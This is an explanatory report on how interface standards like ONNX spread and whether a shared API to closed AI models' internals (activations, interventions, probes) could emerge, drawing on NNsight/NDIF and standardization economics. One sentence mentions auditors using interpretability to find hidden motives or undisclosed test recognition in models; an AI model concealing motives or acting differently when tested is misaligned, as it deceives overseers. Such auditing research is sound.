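# De facto interface standards in AI and the prospects for a shared interface to model internals

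## Interface standards and how they come to be shared

An interface is the agreed form in which one piece of software asks another for something and receives the answer. An application programming interface, or API, is an interface that a program calls, often over the internet. Outsiders have no shared API for reading and altering the internal computations of the most capable commercial AI models. It is an open question whether one would come from the market, from a consortium of companies or from regulation, and which developer would have to move first. Hardly anyone has argued that question in print, and the nearest evidence is the history of three conventions that spread through the AI industry without a formal standards body:

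- ONNX, a file format for trained models, grew out of an agreement between rivals.
- OpenAI's chat completions API, the form in which a program sends a conversation to a model and gets a reply, spread because other companies copied the market leader.
- The Model Context Protocol, a convention for connecting models to outside tools and data, began with one developer, Anthropic, which later handed it to a foundation.

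Training produces a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that define it. When the model processes a text, it uses the weights and the input to compute further numbers, called activations, and the last of these determine the output. Gradients measure how the output would shift if one of these numbers changed. Model internals are the weights, activations and gradients. An intervention is a change that a researcher makes to activations during a run to see what happens to the output. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them and sells a service. Customers of that service have black-box access, meaning they send inputs and see outputs. White-box access includes the internals, and grey-box access lies somewhere between.

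### What an interface standard fixes

An interface standard has to specify both the format of data and its meaning. Two programs may both accept the date "03/04/2026", for example, but one reads it as March 4 and the other as April 3. The standard also has to specify how it may change, including how a program finds out which version it is dealing with and whether software written for an earlier version will still work. Conformance tests, which check whether an implementation does what the specification says, matter most for meaning because, unlike most format errors, errors of meaning often go unnoticed at first.

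A common format reduces the number of converters developers need. Suppose they build models in 10 frameworks (the software in which they design and train a model) and want to run them on 8 runtimes (the software that executes a finished model on particular hardware). Without a common format, every framework needs a converter to every runtime, for a total of 10 × 8 = 80. With one, each framework needs one exporter and each runtime one importer, for a total of 10 + 8 = 18. An eleventh framework would require eight more converters without the format, but only one more exporter with it. The saving shrinks when there are fewer frameworks and runtimes. With three of each, the format reduces the number from 9 to 6, and with two of each it saves nothing. A common format also has a drawback that these counts leave out, since it can carry only what its designers thought to include.

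*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) distinguishes horizontal from vertical compatibility. A platform is horizontally open if rival systems can easily use what people have built for it, as competing browsers display the same web pages. It is vertically open if independent firms can build for it without the owner's permission. Windows was long vertically open but horizontally closed, because anyone could write a Windows program but the program ran only on Windows. An interface to model internals would need both kinds of openness to be of much use as a standard. Vertical openness alone would not create a shared convention, since one developer could let outsiders in through an interface that no other developer uses.

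### Four routes

A convention can become common through market adoption, consortium agreement, formal standardization or legal mandate. In a 1990 survey, the economists Paul David and Shane Greenstein further divided market standards into sponsored ones, which a firm owns and promotes, and unsponsored ones. They put all voluntary standards-writing organizations in a single class and mandated standards in another. The distinction between sponsored and unsponsored standards is useful here because all three of the AI conventions had sponsors.

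In market adoption, each firm picks a design for itself, and the choices may converge. Sometimes sponsors of rival designs fight a standards war, and sometimes one firm is so large that the rest follow it.

A consortium is a group of organizations that jointly controls a specification. Formal bodies such as ISO do something similar under stricter rules. Farrell and Simcoe note that most accredited bodies require a super-majority vote and a formal response to every good-faith objection. The resulting delays are one explanation for a broad shift towards consortia. Neither kind of organization can usually force anyone to comply, so even an approved specification still has to win adopters in the market.

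Only a mandate prevents a firm from blocking a new standard by staying with the old one, as when the US Federal Communications Commission coordinated the change from analog to digital television. Farrell and Simcoe consider government involvement fairly uncontroversial when the gains from coordination are large and there is little room for innovation or doubt about the best design. In highly technical fields, they warn that governments may lack expertise, be captured by the firms they regulate, or lock the industry into whatever standard they pick.

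At least one study has counted how common each route is in computer hardware. Brad Biddle and two colleagues, whom Farrell and Simcoe cite, identified 250 compatibility standards in a typical laptop and estimated, working with Intel, that 44 percent came from consortia, 36 percent from accredited bodies and 20 percent from individual companies. By this estimate, committees produced most of the standards, but the count includes only successful standards, so it doesn't measure how often attempts fail.

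### Network effects, lock-in and bandwagons

Conventions spread in part through network effects, meaning that each user of a convention gains when more people use it. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, distinguish direct effects from indirect ones. An example of a direct effect is that a telephone becomes more useful as more people own telephones. The effect is indirect for a games console, which becomes more attractive as more people own it because studios then write more games for it. AI interfaces mostly have indirect effects, since users of a popular API benefit from the libraries and tools that developers write for it rather than from other people's use as such.

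Users' expectations strongly affect which network wins, because users join the one they expect to win. Competition between incompatible networks therefore tends to be unstable early on and then to tip towards one of them, after which it is hard for others to enter. Users who have built on the winner also face switching costs, because leaving would mean rewriting software, retraining staff and giving up the accumulated tools. Lock-in occurs when these costs keep users from moving to a better alternative. As a result, early adopters influence the long-run outcome more than later ones do, even if there were few of them.

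Economists disagree about how much harm lock-in does. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which some regard as an inferior layout that survived by historical accident. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute the evidence and suggest that markets will usually move to the best available technology when the benefits exceed the cost of switching. Farrell and Simcoe, who describe the dispute, doubt that it can be settled easily, because it is hard to find natural experiments in which the worse product gets an early lead at random.

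Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether the benefits of a common standard can trap an industry in a bad one when a better alternative exists. If all firms have the same preferences and complete information, the industry can't get trapped. Each firm can work out that the others would follow if it moved, so one moves and starts a bandwagon. With incomplete information, the trap becomes possible. Every firm might be glad to switch if the others did, but each stays put because it can't tell whether they would. This is called excess inertia, and it can occur without ill will or conflict of interest.

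### Committees against markets

Usually, though, two firms both want a common standard but each prefers its own. In the notation of Farrell and Simcoe, each firm gets C if they coordinate and B if they go separate ways, with C greater than B, and the firm whose preferred design wins gets a bonus D. When D is tiny, the firms can agree on a standard in a single meeting. As D grows, each becomes less willing to give up its own design.

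Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared two ways of coordinating. In the committee, the parties talk before anyone makes an irrevocable choice. In the market, they do not talk, and coordination succeeds if one party commits first and the other follows. They found that the committee is slower but more likely to achieve coordination, and that it outperforms the market even when speed is valued.

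A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Let a firm earn 3 if its own design becomes the standard, 2 if the rival's does, and 0 if they split, and let every round of delay shrink all payoffs by a tenth. In the market, each firm either commits or waits in every round, and if both commit at once they split. Call the chance that a firm commits p, and the value of the game to it V. In a symmetric equilibrium committing and waiting must pay equally well, so

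3(1 − p) = 2p + 0.9(1 − p)V, where V = 3(1 − p).

This gives p of about 0.42. The firms reach an outcome in 1.5 rounds on average, but 26 percent of the time they end up with incompatible products. Each firm's expected payoff is 1.75.

In the committee, each firm insists or concedes in every round. Talks continue until at least one concedes, and a coin toss decides the outcome if both concede together. By the same reasoning, each firm has about a 0.19 chance of conceding per round. Agreement takes 2.9 rounds on average, nearly twice as long as in the market, but the firms always reach it, and the expected payoff is 2.09. Firms do better in the committee because a member can secure 2 at any moment by conceding, whereas a firm in the market gets 2 from waiting only if its rival commits.

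Farrell and Saloner then combined the two in a committee whose members may also walk out and commit unilaterally. In their model, this hybrid outperforms the pure committee, and so the market too. The more coordination matters relative to the conflict, the more the hybrid behaves like a committee. Farrell and Simcoe see a similar logic in the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many internet protocols, with its motto of "rough consensus and running code". *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) considers another hybrid, in which a neutral party with no special knowledge of which design is better can often improve matters just by breaking deadlocks.

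These results rest on assumptions that real cases may not meet. The models are small, and their parties know their own payoffs and can't reverse their choices. The committee can't buy off a stubborn member, which is realistic for many standards bodies but not all. The most important assumption is that every party prefers any common standard to none. If C is less than B for one of the firms, the problem is no longer coordination, and a better committee won't solve it. That assumption is easy to grant for file formats but in doubt for an interface that gives outsiders access to a closed model's internals, so the ranking of committees above markets does not carry over to that case without further argument.

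### Why a large firm may refuse

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, built the classic model of firms that would rather stay incompatible. Buyers in it pay for the product and for the expected size of its network. Let A be the most that any buyer would pay for the bare product, v(y) the extra value of a network with y users, and z the total sales of all firms. A firm can then charge

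p = A + v(y) − z.

Compatible products share a single y, and each incompatible product has its own. Production costs are zero, and in equilibrium each firm's sales equal its price, so its profit is the square of its sales.

This example again uses invented numbers. Let A be 10, and suppose a network of 12 users is worth 14 to each buyer and a network of 17 is worth 15.5. If buyers expect everybody to join firm 1, it sells 12 units at a price of 10 + 14 − 12 = 12 and earns 144. Firm 2 has an expected network of zero and could charge only 10 − 12 = −2, so it stays out. If the products are compatible, the firms sell 17 units between them at a price of 8.5, and each earns about 72, half of what firm 1 earned before. Buyers' surplus, which in this model is half the square of total sales, doubles from 72 to about 144.

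Compatibility raises the two firms' joint profit by only 0.5, so if making the products compatible costs more than that, firm 2 can't profitably pay firm 1 enough to agree, even though buyers would gain far more than the cost. Katz and Shapiro prove more generally that, even with unrestricted side payments, firms may fail to reach compatibility that would benefit society, because they can't collect all of the benefit. They also find that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, while small firms tend to favour it, in some cases even where its cost to society exceeds its benefit. In *Choosing How to Compete*, Besen and Farrell (1994) describe firms as choosing between a battle to establish a standard and ordinary competition within one, and firms in the same industry may prefer different options.

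Platform owners also have a reason to open their interfaces, because they gain when others build useful things for their platforms. Researchers at Xerox gave away the Ethernet networking protocol through a standards organization, assuring other firms that Xerox would not later raise the price of access. Farrell and Simcoe start from this reasoning but list exceptions, including owners with a large installed base and owners whose independent suppliers would strengthen a competing platform. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms probably seek incompatibility too often, and they favour public policy that leans cautiously towards compatibility.

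A leader that doesn't want compatibility can't always prevent it, because some technical means don't require its cooperation. Katz and Shapiro distinguish a joint standard, which any necessary participant can veto, from an adapter, which one firm can build alone. In the 1960s Honeywell wrote a program that let its computers run software written for IBM machines, without IBM's participation. A firm can also imitate a rival's published specification without the rival's help. The leader may still try to block such efforts, as Nintendo did when it used intellectual property in an encryption chip to stop Atari's converter for Nintendo games.

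The adapter route looks much weaker for the internals of closed models, though this is an inference from the theory and not a finding in it. A competitor can copy a service's external interface by studying its responses, but it cannot write an adapter to activations that never leave the developer's servers. Each developer can therefore veto a shared interface to its own model's internals, and the smaller firms that usually overcome a leader's resistance by building adapters cannot do so here.

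## What an interface to model internals would have to do

The operations that researchers need determine what a developer would agree to by joining a shared interface. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens, and a small network processes each token separately. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a score, or logit, for every token that could come next, then converts the logits into probabilities.

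### The operations

Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, divide work on internals into inspecting, steering and editing. As requests to a server, most experiments come down to six operations:

- Read the activations at a named layer and token.
- Change them during a run, by replacing them, setting them to zero or adding a vector.
- Obtain the probabilities or logits of possible next tokens.
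- Compute gradients.
- Train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations.
- Repeat an experiment on several checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, or on related models of different sizes.

Reading activations can show that they contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The model completes "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Paris". If a researcher replaces one layer's activations at the end of "Louvre" with those from the end of "Colosseum" in a matching sentence, the model answers "Rome". This technique, called activation patching, shows that the model's answer depends on what that layer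 holds at that token.

Gradients reduce the computation needed to find such places. A 12-layer model with a 10-token prompt has 120 places to patch, so testing them one by one takes 120 altered runs. If g is the gradient of some output with respect to the activations h at one place, then patching in h′ changes the output by roughly g · (h′ − h). A single backward pass computes g for all 120 places. The estimate gets worse as the change gets larger, so researchers still confirm promising cases by patching.

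A developer could allow some of these operations and refuse others. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, note that a researcher can learn something by zeroing part of a model without seeing the values it held. A server could likewise train a probe on activations and return only the probe's results.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain direction in a model's activations stands for Rome, and wants to know whether adding it changes what the model says about the Eiffel Tower. The model is the smallest version of GPT-2, an open-weight model from OpenAI with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. The request would run as follows:

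1. The researcher sends the name and exact version of the model, the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the place to intervene (the output of the sixth layer, at the last token), a vector v of 768 numbers and a strength α.
2. The server turns the prompt into tokens and runs the first six layers.
3. It copies the activations h at the last token, so that it can return them.
4. It puts h + αv in place of h.
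5. It runs the other six layers on the altered activations and computes the logits.
6. It returns h and the probabilities of the next token, which the researcher compares with those from an unaltered run.

The probability of token i follows from the logits z by

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)).

Suppose the only candidates are Paris, Rome and London, with logits of 5, 3 and 2 in the unaltered run. Paris then has a probability of 84 percent and Rome 11 percent. If the added vector changes the logits to 4.5, 4 and 2, Paris falls to 59 percent and Rome rises to 36 percent. Paris is still the most likely answer, so an interface that returned only that answer would hide a large effect. Token probabilities therefore belong on the list, even though they are outputs rather than internals.

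The order of the steps would be the same for every transformer, and so would the arithmetic and the form of the reply. The details in the request would not. NNsight is a Python library for such experiments from the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research project based at Northeastern University. It takes the names of layers from each model's own code, as the examples in NDIF's *nnsight* documentation show:

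| | GPT-2 (smallest) | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 32 |
| Numbers per token | 768 | 4,096 |
| Name of the sixth layer | transformer.h[5] | model.layers[5] |
| Name of the step that computes logits | lm_head | lm_head |

Models also split text differently, so the same word may be the fifth token of a prompt in one model and the third in another. A shared interface could hide most of these differences behind common names, but it could not make the vector portable. A vector that represents Rome in GPT-2 has the wrong number of dimensions for Llama, and even two models of equal width learn different directions in training. Researchers would therefore have to find the right vector again in each model, even if the standard specified how to add it.

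One danger is that code written for one model will run on another but do something different. A GPT-2 layer returns a bundle whose first item holds the activations, so a user writes "output[0]" to get them. If another model's layer returns the activations directly, "output[0]" selects only those for the first prompt in the batch. A researcher who meant to alter the activations for every prompt then alters them for just one, and no error message appears.

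Conformance tests could catch some of this without anyone revealing weights. Adding a vector of zeros to the activations should leave the output unchanged. Another test would replace the activations of every token at one layer with those from a second prompt of equal length. In a standard transformer, this should reproduce the second prompt's output, up to rounding, because the later layers receive no other input. A server that numbered its layers wrongly would still pass if it made the same mistake in reading and writing, so outsiders would have to trust the developer's numbering.

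### A research API without internals

The closest published proposal for closed models leaves out most of this. Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers offer "research APIs" that give trusted outsiders more access than commercial customers get. They sorted access into five categories: sampling outputs, fine-tuning (training a finished model further), inspecting internals, modifying internals, and a "meta" category of training data, checkpoints, related models and background information.

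They then examined 66 AI safety papers, collected in April 2023, to see what kind of model access each had used. Of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, 14 used models that the researchers or their own organization had built, 9 used open models and 2 used a mixture. None relied on an API alone, but 5 of the 15 papers on evaluating models did. Private firms produced 37 of the 66 papers and used their own models in 26 of them. Academics produced 18 and had inside access for only 1.

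The sample started with publications from five AI organizations and grew to include papers that cited them, so it probably overstates how much of the field works with inside access. The zero for interpretability also doesn't measure demand, because no API on the market offered access to model internals.

In twelve interviews, seven researchers, all academics, said that access strongly influenced which projects they took up. Those asked about interpretability thought it required nearly full access to the model, though one allowed that "In the future maybe we can fit this stuff behind an API". They disagreed on whether a service could support such work without revealing the model's internal values. One thought a researcher could map where a model handles a piece of information without seeing any activations. Another said any such service would reveal a good deal about the architecture, such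 as the number and size of its parts. One interviewee also said that all existing techniques worked on activations. If that is still true, an interface could be useful without giving direct access to weights.

Bucknall and Trager recommended five features for the research API: information about the model and its training, logits with a choice of sampling methods, versions that stay available after newer models appear, fine-tuning, and families of related models. They deliberately left out reading and changing internals because they judged the internals too sensitive and the methods too immature.

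The second reason has since weakened. Huang and colleagues describe methods that researchers have applied to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. They also describe methods that turn activations into plain language, which expert auditors use to look for hidden motives or signs that a model has recognized a test without saying so. The first reason still holds. Bucknall and Trager themselves note that someone with comprehensive access to activations can approximately reconstruct the weights, and that risk is much of the downside of an internals interface for a developer.

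### NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

NNsight and NDIF provide what Bucknall and Trager left out, though for open-weight models. NDIF keeps large models loaded on a shared cluster, with funding from the US National Science Foundation, and researchers send it experiments through the NNsight interface.

In NNsight, whose design Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, a user writes ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used framework, inside a marked block. NNsight records this code as an intervention graph instead of executing it immediately. The model already has a computation graph, a network of values and the operations that connect them. The intervention graph is smaller and connects to the model's graph through getters, which carry values out of the model, and setters, which carry values back in. In the Eiffel Tower example, a getter takes h from the sixth layer, one operation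 adds αv, and a setter passes the sum to the seventh.

The combined graph must not contain a loop. An experiment can't use a value from layer 9 to alter layer 3 in the same run, because layer 3 has finished by then. The user would need a second run. NNsight can bundle several runs into one session so that the intermediate values stay on the server.

NNsight then converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF, which inserts the extra operations into the loaded model, runs it and returns only the values the user marked for saving. If a model is too large for one machine, each machine that holds part of it receives the whole graph. The server accepts only operations on an approved list and gives no direct access to the weights, so many researchers can share one copy of a model without interfering with one another.

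Garçon, an internal system that Anthropic had by 2021, also lets the company's researchers study large models remotely, but it runs whatever code they write. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, this makes it unsafe for users to share a copy, so each needs their own. Garçon shows that at least one closed developer has long had a remote interface to internals for its own staff. A developer would have to restrict such an interface before opening it to outsiders, and NDIF's approved list is one way to do that.

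Running the experiment on the server that hosts the model also greatly reduces data transfer. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations for one token take up 33 kilobytes, and all layers' activations for a 1,000-token prompt take up 4.1 gigabytes. Sending that much data over a connection of 60 megabytes per second takes more than a minute. If the researcher only wants the difference between two logits, the server can compute it and send back a few bytes.

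Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, a service in which volunteers' machines each hold some of a model's layers. The two were about equally fast for ordinary use, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching, because Petals has to send activations to the user's computer to be changed and then receive them back. They also compared NDIF with a computing cluster on which researchers load the model themselves. NDIF avoided the loading time, which grew almost in proportion to the model's size, but added a roughly constant communication delay. Overall, NDIF was faster for models of about 3 billion parameters (individual weights) or more. On a single machine, NNsight patched Llama 3.1 8B in 0.335 seconds, against 0.332 to 0.352 for three other libraries, so its flexibility barely slows it down. The developers ran these tests themselves, on batches of 32 examples, and a busy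 public service may perform differently.

They also surveyed 184 papers on the internals of open-weight transformers, drawn from the citations of one review article, and noted the largest model in each. They measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns about 25 percent. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied models that scored below 40 percent, even though much better open-weight models were available. The median released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model under study in 2019–2020 and 10.3 times as large by 2024.

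Cost and engineering explain some of that gap, since a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics memory just to run. The methods may explain another part. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees said in 2023 that interpretability techniques weren't yet practical for the largest models. Secrecy can't explain the gap, because the survey covered only work on models that anyone may download. A shared interface to closed models would solve the computing problem, because the developer already runs the model, but it would not by itself make the methods work at that scale.

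NNsight has changed since the paper. According to NDIF, the user's code now runs alongside the model and waits for each value until the model has produced it. Simple requests look much the same, but requests for gradients must now go inside a separate block for the backward pass, so researchers have to rewrite older gradient experiments. That is tolerable in a research library, but auditors who had built their procedures on the interface would want firmer promises about compatibility between versions.

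### TransformerLens and other shared tools

TransformerLens is an open-source library that, according to its project description, lets users store any internal activation and edit, remove or replace activations while the model runs. It gives the same point the same name in every model, whereas NNsight keeps each model's own names. An experiment written in TransformerLens for one model can therefore often run on another with few changes.

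This convenience used to take a lot of work, because the library had a single implementation of the transformer and its maintainers had to fit every new architecture into it. A funding proposal on Manifund, a grants platform, described the many reimplementations and checks this involved. Version 3.0, which TransformerLens (2026) announced on April 17, replaced the single implementation with a bridge. The bridge leaves each model's own code in place and uses an adapter to translate between that code and the common names. At release, version 3.0 supported 48 architectures and 9,000 models.

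As with a common file format, a new architecture needs only one adapter, however many tools use the common names. According to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, the maintainers will support the old way of loading models throughout version 3 and remove it in the next major version.

Several other tools offer some of the same functions. Pyvene lets researchers describe interventions as configurations, and it can run on top of NNsight. Baukit is a smaller set of utilities for tracing and editing activations, and Penzai does similar work in JAX, a rival framework to PyTorch. Neuronpedia is a public website where people browse and test features, mostly from open-weight models. Features are patterns in a model's activations that seem to represent a concept. NNsight now also connects to vLLM, a system for serving models quickly to many users, so researchers can intervene on models running in software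 built for commercial-style serving. In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues still listed vLLM among the systems that offered only black-box access.

### What closed developers' public APIs return

The most careful catalogue of closed APIs, by Bucknall and Trager, describes them as of August 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all returned text and let users adjust how the model chose among likely tokens. Only OpenAI returned token probabilities, for at most five candidates per position, and only OpenAI offered fine-tuning as a standard feature. None of the three let customers read or change weights, activations or gradients. OpenAI and Google offered embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, but these did not show a model's intermediate layers as it wrote an answer.

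In a January 2025 revision of their paper, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues still described commercial APIs as lacking activations and gradients. Developers have meanwhile begun to return summaries of a model's reasoning, but these are only more text, and researchers cannot check them against the model's computation or use them to intervene in it. The evidence for 2026 is thinner. Huang and colleagues write that people interact with AI almost entirely through prompts and outputs. This is consistent with closed APIs still withholding activations, but it is a general remark and not based on a check of each service.

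### Where the shared convention stops

Researchers mostly share a convention for open-weight models. They agree on the operations, and many of their tools build on PyTorch, but they don't share one set of names or one request format. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call their design a technical standard, and anyone may set up a server with NDIF's code, but the request format is specific to NNsight, and TransformerLens has different names for the same points in a model. Researchers tolerate these differences because they can download the model and convert their code to whichever tool they prefer.

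With a closed model they have no such fallback. *NNsight and NDIF* acknowledges that the system gives no access to GPT-4 or Claude, and urges commercial providers to adopt the approach. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024), David Bau, one of NNsight's developers, proposed a network of hosts that all use the same interface. Some would have safeguards against the theft of closed weights, and some would act as neutral third parties between model developers and their customers. Limits on outgoing data would make extracting a large model slow and easy to notice. Bau presented the publicly funded NDIF service as a pilot for later commercial or regulatory use. The plan comes from the people who built the tool, and running open models does not test whether the safeguards would protect closed weights.

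The adapter might take little work to write. According to the Manifund proposal, connecting a new architecture would require configuring one file. The proposal also mentioned research in closed environments as a possible use. For a closed model, only the developer could write that file, and publishing it would reveal some of the architecture.

A design that exposes less of the model seems possible, though these sources don't propose it. The researcher could send two sets of prompts, one about Rome and one not, and the server could compute the difference between their average activations and store it under a label. The researcher would then use the label to ask the server to add that difference "halfway through the model", and would receive only token probabilities. The Eiffel Tower experiment would still work, without the activations or their width leaving the developer's servers. Work that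 needs the raw activations, such as finding features nobody has thought to look for, would be much harder.

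## ONNX and agreement among rivals

A shared interface to closed models would need several competing developers to accept one specification. The file format ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is the best evidence in AI that competitors can do this without pressure from a regulator or a dominant firm.

The case for the consortium route is that firms that agree on a format early, before any design has won, can keep selling their own frameworks, chips and cloud services, and can sell them to a larger market. None of them has to accept a rival's product. In terms of the committee model, firms gain a lot from coordinating and only a little more from getting their own design.

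### From Toffee to a foundation

ONNX began as a way to fix a problem inside Facebook. The company's researchers built models in PyTorch, where a model is an ordinary program and easy to change, but its products ran on Caffe2, another Facebook framework tuned for speed and for phones. *Facebook and Microsoft introduce new open ecosystem for interchangeable AI frameworks* (Quiñonero Candela, 2017) describes how organizations with this split either made researchers work in the production system or translated models by hand. The PyTorch team wrote an exporter for a format it called Toffee, and early PyTorch source code contains a conversion function named "ToToffeeIR".

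On September 7, 2017, Facebook and Microsoft announced the format under its present name. Microsoft described it as a joint development, though the Toffee code suggests that the design started at Facebook. Microsoft had its own framework, the Cognitive Toolkit, and neither company had to give up its framework for the other's. Both trailed Google, whose TensorFlow was then the most widely used framework. This fits Katz and Shapiro's finding that firms with small networks tend to favour compatibility, but neither announcement mentions Google, so it is a guess that competition with Google was a motive.

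Hardware companies had the clearest reason to join. Microsoft explained that developers who found a way to speed up neural networks often had to build it into each framework separately, and that ONNX would let them build it once. Within three months, AMD, ARM, Huawei, IBM, Intel, NVIDIA and Qualcomm had announced support, according to Facebook's *ONNX v1 released* (2017). Several of these firms compete directly in chips. Amazon's cloud division had also joined the two founders in presenting version 1. That version worked for most vision models, but its developers postponed much of what language models needed.

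In November 2019 ONNX moved to a neutral owner, the LF AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The LF AI Foundation (2019) counted more than 30 registered companies and 138 contributors, and listed 30 firms with ONNX in their products, including Apple, Alibaba and Tencent. The move mainly changed who held ONNX, since the project kept its license, governance structure and development practices.

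Microsoft did much of the practical work. The company says it helped build exporters for PyTorch, TensorFlow and other tools, and that it used ONNX in Windows, Office and Bing. In 2018 it open-sourced ONNX Runtime, a program that runs ONNX files on many kinds of hardware.

ONNX was only partly designed by committee. Two firms published a working format, others adopted it, and two years later a foundation took over. This looks more like Farrell and Saloner's hybrid, in which committee members talk but may also commit on their own. ONNX now has a steering committee, open working groups and a yearly roadmap.

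### What the format fixes

An ONNX file describes a model as a graph of computations. Each node applies an operator, such as matrix multiplication, to named inputs and gives its outputs new names. Every output name must be unique. The graph cannot contain cycles, and its nodes must be listed so that each comes after the nodes that produce its inputs. The values passed between nodes are mostly tensors, arrays of numbers with a stated type, such as 32-bit floating-point numbers. The weights are also tensors and are stored alongside the graph.

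The smallest example in the ONNX documentation is a linear regression with two nodes. With inputs (2, 3), coefficients (4, 5) and a bias of 1, the "MatMul" node computes 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23 and the "Add" node adds the bias to get 24. A runtime that implements those two operators can run the model without any information about where it came from.

That works only if everybody means the same thing by "MatMul", so ONNX has a fixed list of operators with defined behavior. New models need new operators, so ONNX uses numbered operator sets to let the list grow without breaking old files. Suppose set 1 contains operator A, set 2 adds B, and set 3 changes how A behaves. A model that declares set 2 always uses the original A, even on a runtime that also supports set 3. Under ONNX's rules, almost any change to an operator requires a new version, even adding an optional setting whose default preserves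 the old behavior.

A runtime must either support every operator in the sets that a model declares or reject the model. Companies may add operators under their own names, but a model that uses them runs only on runtimes that implement them. A company can therefore support the standard and still tie its customers to its own extensions.

### One model from export to loading

Wang, Chu and Crepaldi, in *Export a PyTorch model to ONNX*, follow a small image classifier through the whole process. It takes a 32-by-32-pixel grayscale image and returns ten scores. Its five layers have 61,706 weights in total, calculated from the layer sizes, and its program has 12 operations.

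The developer gives PyTorch's exporter the model and one example input, here an image of random numbers. The exporter works out the graph, breaks complicated operations into simpler ones and translates those into ONNX operators. The resulting file uses four bytes per weight and is roughly 250 kilobytes. A checker confirms that the file is well formed. ONNX Runtime then loads it without the original program. The developer runs the same random image through both versions and compares the ten scores from each.

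The comparison matters because a well-formed file can still compute the wrong thing. In 2017 the exporter ran a model once and recorded the operations it performed. Quiñonero Candela's announcement gives the example of a program that sets x to 2y, then sets z to x + y if a condition holds and to x × y otherwise. If the condition holds during the recording, the file includes x + y but not x × y. With y = 3, it will return 9 even when the condition fails and the original program would return 18. Facebook accepted this limit because in many models such conditions never change once the model is in use. PyTorch now recommends a newer exporter that captures the graph by a different method.

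### Google's absence and the Khronos rival

Google was the largest missing member. In December 2017 Facebook could offer only converters "contributed" by the community for TensorFlow, and Google does not appear in the foundation's 2019 list. TensorFlow models could still be converted to ONNX because TensorFlow was open source, so outsiders could write the converter. The converter was an adapter in Katz and Shapiro's sense, and it meant that the coalition didn't need the market leader's consent.

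The Khronos Group, the consortium behind the graphics standard OpenGL, developed a competing specification called the Neural Network Exchange Format (NNEF). Its members proposed the format in 2015, two years before ONNX was announced. They published a provisional version in December 2017, the same month as ONNX's version 1, and ratified it in August 2018.

NNEF never caught up with ONNX. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 92 users of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Of these, 39 used ONNX, while 15 used any other conversion tool, NNEF included. Only 4 percent of the people contacted replied, so the exact shares mean little, but the gap is wide. This is probably because ONNX was built into frameworks that developers already used, while NNEF's consortium had to persuade framework makers to adopt the format after its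 members had agreed on it. NNEF shows that a consortium can approve a specification that the market doesn't adopt, though one pair of formats can't show how often this happens.

### Where conversion fails

Jajal and colleagues also analyzed 200 resolved bug reports about ONNX converters, half for the PyTorch converter and half for the TensorFlow one. A typical converter loads the model, replaces each of its operations with ONNX equivalents, optimizes the graph, writes the file and validates it. The replacement step, which they call node conversion, accounted for 74 percent of the failures. It is hard because operations in different systems don't match one to one. PyTorch's "max", for instance, returns both the largest value in a row and its position, which takes two operators in ONNX.

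In 56 percent of the reports the converter crashed. In 33 percent it produced what Jajal and colleagues call a wrong model, a valid file that behaves differently from the original. That figure is a share of reported failures and says nothing about how often conversion goes wrong, so they ran a second test. They took 1,761 real models that existed in both PyTorch and TensorFlow versions, and generated another 3,544 artificial ones at random to exercise unusual combinations of operators. They tried to convert each model, load it into ONNX Runtime and reproduce the original's output:

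| Outcome | Real, TensorFlow | Real, PyTorch | Artificial, TensorFlow | Artificial, PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed in Hugging Face's preparation step | 456 | 342 | – | – |
| Failed in the converter | 65 | 20 | 800 | 2 |
| Would not load | 19 | 27 | 757 | 741 |
| Gave different output | 9 | 11 | 220 | 100 |
| Matched the original | 1,212 | 1,361 | 43 | 881 |
| Total | 1,761 | 1,761 | 1,820 | 1,724 |

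Only about 1 percent of real models came out silently wrong, compared with 9 percent of artificial ones. Even these figures may overstate the harm, because some of the mismatches may be rounding. Jajal and colleagues counted any difference of 10⁻⁷ or more as a mismatch, whereas another testing tool allows 10⁻³. For someone who wants a working file, the larger problem is that 27 percent of attempts with real models failed, mostly before they reached the ONNX converters.

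Mismatched and correct models used almost the same operators, but 312 of the 320 mismatched artificial models contained a sequence of operators that never occurred in a correct model. The errors had little to do with individual operators, so a test that checks operators one at a time would miss them. An interface to internals would probably have the same problem. A server might pass separate tests for reading activations and for changing them, but still fail when a researcher does both in one run.

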